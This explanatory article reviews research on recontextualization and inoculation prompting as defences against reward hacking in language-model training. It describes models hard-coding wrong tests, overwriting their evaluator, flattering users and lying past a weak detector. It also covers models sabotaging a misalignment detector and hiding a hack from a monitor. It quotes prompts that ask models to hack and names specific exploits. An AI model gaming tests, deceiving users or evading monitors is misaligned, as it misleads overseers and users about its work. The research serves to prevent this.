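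Azarbal and colleagues report that the reverse contrast, which encourages hacking at sampling but not at the update, produced a reward hacker even when the labels were perfect. The formula doesn't predict this, because perfect labels leave no hacks to imitate. The outputs must therefore have carried the tendency to hack in some other form. The team notes that a model's reasoning can show this tendency even when the final answer doesn't, and that a model might also pick up traces of the sampling prompt that no reader would notice.

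### Wrong tests and overwritten tests

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote solutions to simple Python problems. Each prompt showed three tests, the first of which was always wrong, and the reward was the number of these tests the solution passed. For example, the task might be to square a number, with a first test that requires the output 5 for the input 2. A correct function fails that test, but a function that returns 5 for the input 2 and the true square for every other input gets the full reward.

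The discouraging prompt was an instruction to write a general solution and never hard-code test cases. The permissive prompt allowed anything that made the tests pass, including code that works only for those tests. The team again fine-tuned on the highest-scoring outputs and tested the model without either instruction. Ordinary training raised the share of solutions that passed the incorrect test to about 33%. Sampling under the discouraging prompt and training under the permissive one held that share to about 11%, and more than 53% of solutions were correct.

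Recontextualization improved behavior even when the model wrote only one solution per problem, so the reward could not be used to choose between solutions. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from teaching the model to act as if the discouraging prompt were always there. This resembles context distillation, an older technique in which a trainer adds an instruction while the model writes and removes it for training.

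The version that Azarbal and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, adds a more drastic exploit, in which the model overwrites the function that evaluates its code. They report that recontextualization also prevents models from learning this exploit.

### Paying for flattery

The 2026 version also covers sycophancy. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had been through little more than pretraining, in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote responses, the team selected some using a reward from GPT-4o mini that favored both quality and sycophancy, and then fine-tuned the model on them. Half of the requests could provoke flattery, and the rest were ordinary, such as a request for baby shower ideas.

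One system prompt told the model to put user satisfaction first, "even if that means being sycophantic". Another asked for a balanced perspective, and a neutral one said only that the model was an AI assistant. Recontextualization means sampling responses under one prompt and training on them under another. When the team sampled under the balanced prompt and trained under the neutral one, the model's responses were high quality, scoring about 8.7, and showed little sycophancy. Over three runs, the best recontextualized models averaged about 16.5 on the team's measure of true reward, compared with 15.5 for ordinary training. Recontextualization did no harm on ordinary questions, which gave the model little opportunity for flattery.

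This result is useful because the best training prompt didn't ask for anything bad, so a trainer could use it without teaching the model to disregard an instruction.

### A detector that misses some lies

One experiment used full reinforcement learning with a lie detector. Azarbal and colleagues trained a reward model on emails from an assistant, with a score of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it caught. If the detector catches a lie with probability $r$, the expected score for lying is

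$$2(1 - r) - r = 2 - 3r,$$

which is higher than the score for honesty only if $r$ is below one third. The weak detector caught 70% of lies, so lying at random wouldn't pay. Lies of a kind that it usually missed would.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward for about 300 steps. Ordinary training raised the deception rate by as much as 48.6 percentage points. When they added "be honest to the user" for sampling and removed it for the update, the rate fell by 1.7 points. Strong regularization, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, could also prevent deception, but it kept the model from earning much more reward.

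The team later found a problem with this result. As in Hindsight instruction Replay, the probability ratio compared two different prompts, so it often fell outside the algorithm's limits and many answers contributed nothing to the update. Results were about as good when the team artificially produced the same pattern of ratios in ordinary training, or used random prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the meaning of the prompts kept the model honest, since much of the effect may come from limiting how far the model could change. The team now recommends using the training prompt for both probabilities in the ratio, so that it starts at exactly 1 and this accidental limit disappears.

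### When the reward was sound

A trainer may not know whether the reward is flawed enough to need any of this. Azarbal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. These are the results, with standard errors in brackets:

| Training | Deception rate | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% (0.7) | 1.97 (0.06) | 1.90 (0.08) |
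| Recontextualized | 6.0% (0.8) | 1.81 (0.03) | 1.71 (0.06) |

(The 11.2% in the first row doesn't match the 25% that they give elsewhere for the start of training.)

With a good detector, ordinary training was enough to teach honesty. Recontextualization, which here added no instruction at sampling and "lie to the user" at the update, improved true reward about 80% as much as ordinary training did. The 1.6-point difference in deception is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gap in training reward is probably real.

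In discussing the drawbacks of recontextualization, the team wrote that it raised both training reward and true reward, but cautioned that this evidence came from only one setting. A forum commenter objected that this left out the run with the strong detector, where both rewards were lower than with ordinary training. The commenter argued that the method helps only if ordinary training would have taught the bad behavior, so it is hard to justify when a trainer is unsure whether it would.

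One of the researchers accepted the point about the numbers and clarified that recontextualization may hurt learning but still allows large gains in reward, larger than those possible with regularization strong enough to prevent gaming. The table supports this narrower claim. It also supports the commenter's point, since a trainer who already had a good reward would have lost some learning in exchange for protection that wasn't needed.

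The commenter suggested using a classifier that takes little compute to decide which prompts need recontextualization. The team liked the idea but noted that behavior that is hard to catch with a reward may be equally hard to catch with a classifier. A very low threshold might help, because the classifier would only have to exclude prompts that are clearly safe.

### Permission to hack in production training

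Recontextualization is meant to keep hacks out of the sampled data. Anthropic tried a different approach in MacDiarmid and colleagues' November 2025 study of reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack also began to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that one model produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat but not in programming tasks.

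Anthropic then changed the system prompt during training to state that reward hacking was allowed, using the same prompt for both sampling and the update. The model kept hacking, but the hacking no longer led to wider misbehavior.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses five prompts that illustrate how far such instructions can range:

| Attitude to hacking | What the prompt tells the model |
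|---|---|
| Request | "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", because this helps to find flaws in the training environments |
| Permission | The only goal is to pass the grading script |
| Neutral | Language models have shown these behaviors during reinforcement learning |
| Prohibition | "do not resort to reward hacks" |
| Condemnation | "Only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use egregious reward hacks like these." |

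The wording in the table comes from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses the same request but first describes specific hacks, such as ending a program with a success code before any test has run. These descriptions could also show the model an exploit it would not have found by itself.

In Anthropic's study, strict prompts against hacking made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. A likely reason is that training still rewarded hacks, so a model that hacked despite the prohibition was rewarded for defying its instructions. If the prompt permits hacking, the same hack follows the instructions, and rewarding it doesn't reinforce defiance.

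This is consistent with the benefit of discouraging prompts in recontextualization, which includes the prohibition only during sampling. The prohibition is no longer in the prompt when the update reinforces a hack that the model produced despite it.

### Whether hacking stops when the permission is removed

When the instruction permits hacking in both sampling and training, the model hacks more and gets less practice at solving the tasks properly. In the lie-detector experiment, using "lie to the user" in both places gave no advantage over ordinary training. One of the researchers explained in the forum discussion that the prompt may reduce how much the lying carries over but also puts more lies into the data, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

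*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much better outcome. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by editing the test file or replacing the function that checks the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time during training with a permissive prompt, but cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the prompt for testing.

However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues as showing that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* compares inoculation with monitors that penalize hacks or exclude them from the update, using a benchmark in which a Qwen model learned within about 100 steps to hack 79% of the time.

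The Countdown-Code prompt pointed to one loophole in one kind of puzzle, so a model could easily learn to cheat only when it sees that sentence. Production training has many environments and many hacks, and a model that has learned to look for hacks may use them without being told it can. None of these studies compares all the combinations of sampling and training prompts on the same production tasks, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic would have gained by changing the prompt only at the update.

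Inoculation and recontextualization also differ when the model is tested with the permissive prompt still in place. Inoculation can leave a trigger that brings the behavior back. Azarbal and colleagues found that their models misbehaved most when the test prompt encouraged it, but recontextualization also reduced misbehavior most under those prompts, relative to the original model. The reduction makes sense because training had paired such prompts with mostly good outputs. It can be inconvenient, though, because developers sometimes want a model to hack on request to find flaws in a new training environment.

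### Laboratory use in 2026

Anthropic states in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings" for reward hacking. Although it had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, it observed no significant increase in hacking over earlier models, except for a moderate rise in overeager behavior when the model operated a computer's graphical interface. Anthropic had also introduced tools that look for mismatches between prompts and rewards, and the report doesn't separate their effects from those of inoculation prompting.

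The report describes a side effect of inoculation prompts. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage power-seeking, math problems with an inoculation prompt scored highest, though no environment scored above 18.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes inoculation as a "backup mitigation". Anthropic relied first on finding and fixing flawed environments before training and on monitoring the model's behavior during it. In a test on realistic reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough for each to count as a severe issue. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. So a prompt that protects the model from learning a bad lesson can also hide the hack from the people trying to fix the environment. A trainer could avoid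 this by giving the monitor the original prompt.

Prompts may remain necessary because reward hacks are so persistent. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus that had learned to hack its rewards. The model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks before that training, and the researchers consider reward hacking a plausible cause of its later misalignment. They expect hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and recommend testing environments and monitoring, combined with inoculation to limit the consequences of the hacks that get through.

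If the permission is in plain English, a user of the finished model can type it. Africa and Holmes replace it with an invented token. They first teach a frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. In a test on a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English version of the prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation in English and 0.1% after inoculation with the token. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment. In two other models, an attacker with access to the weights could still find strings that brought back part of the behavior. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the token would also be present at sampling, where it could make the model misbehave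 more often, as an English prompt can.
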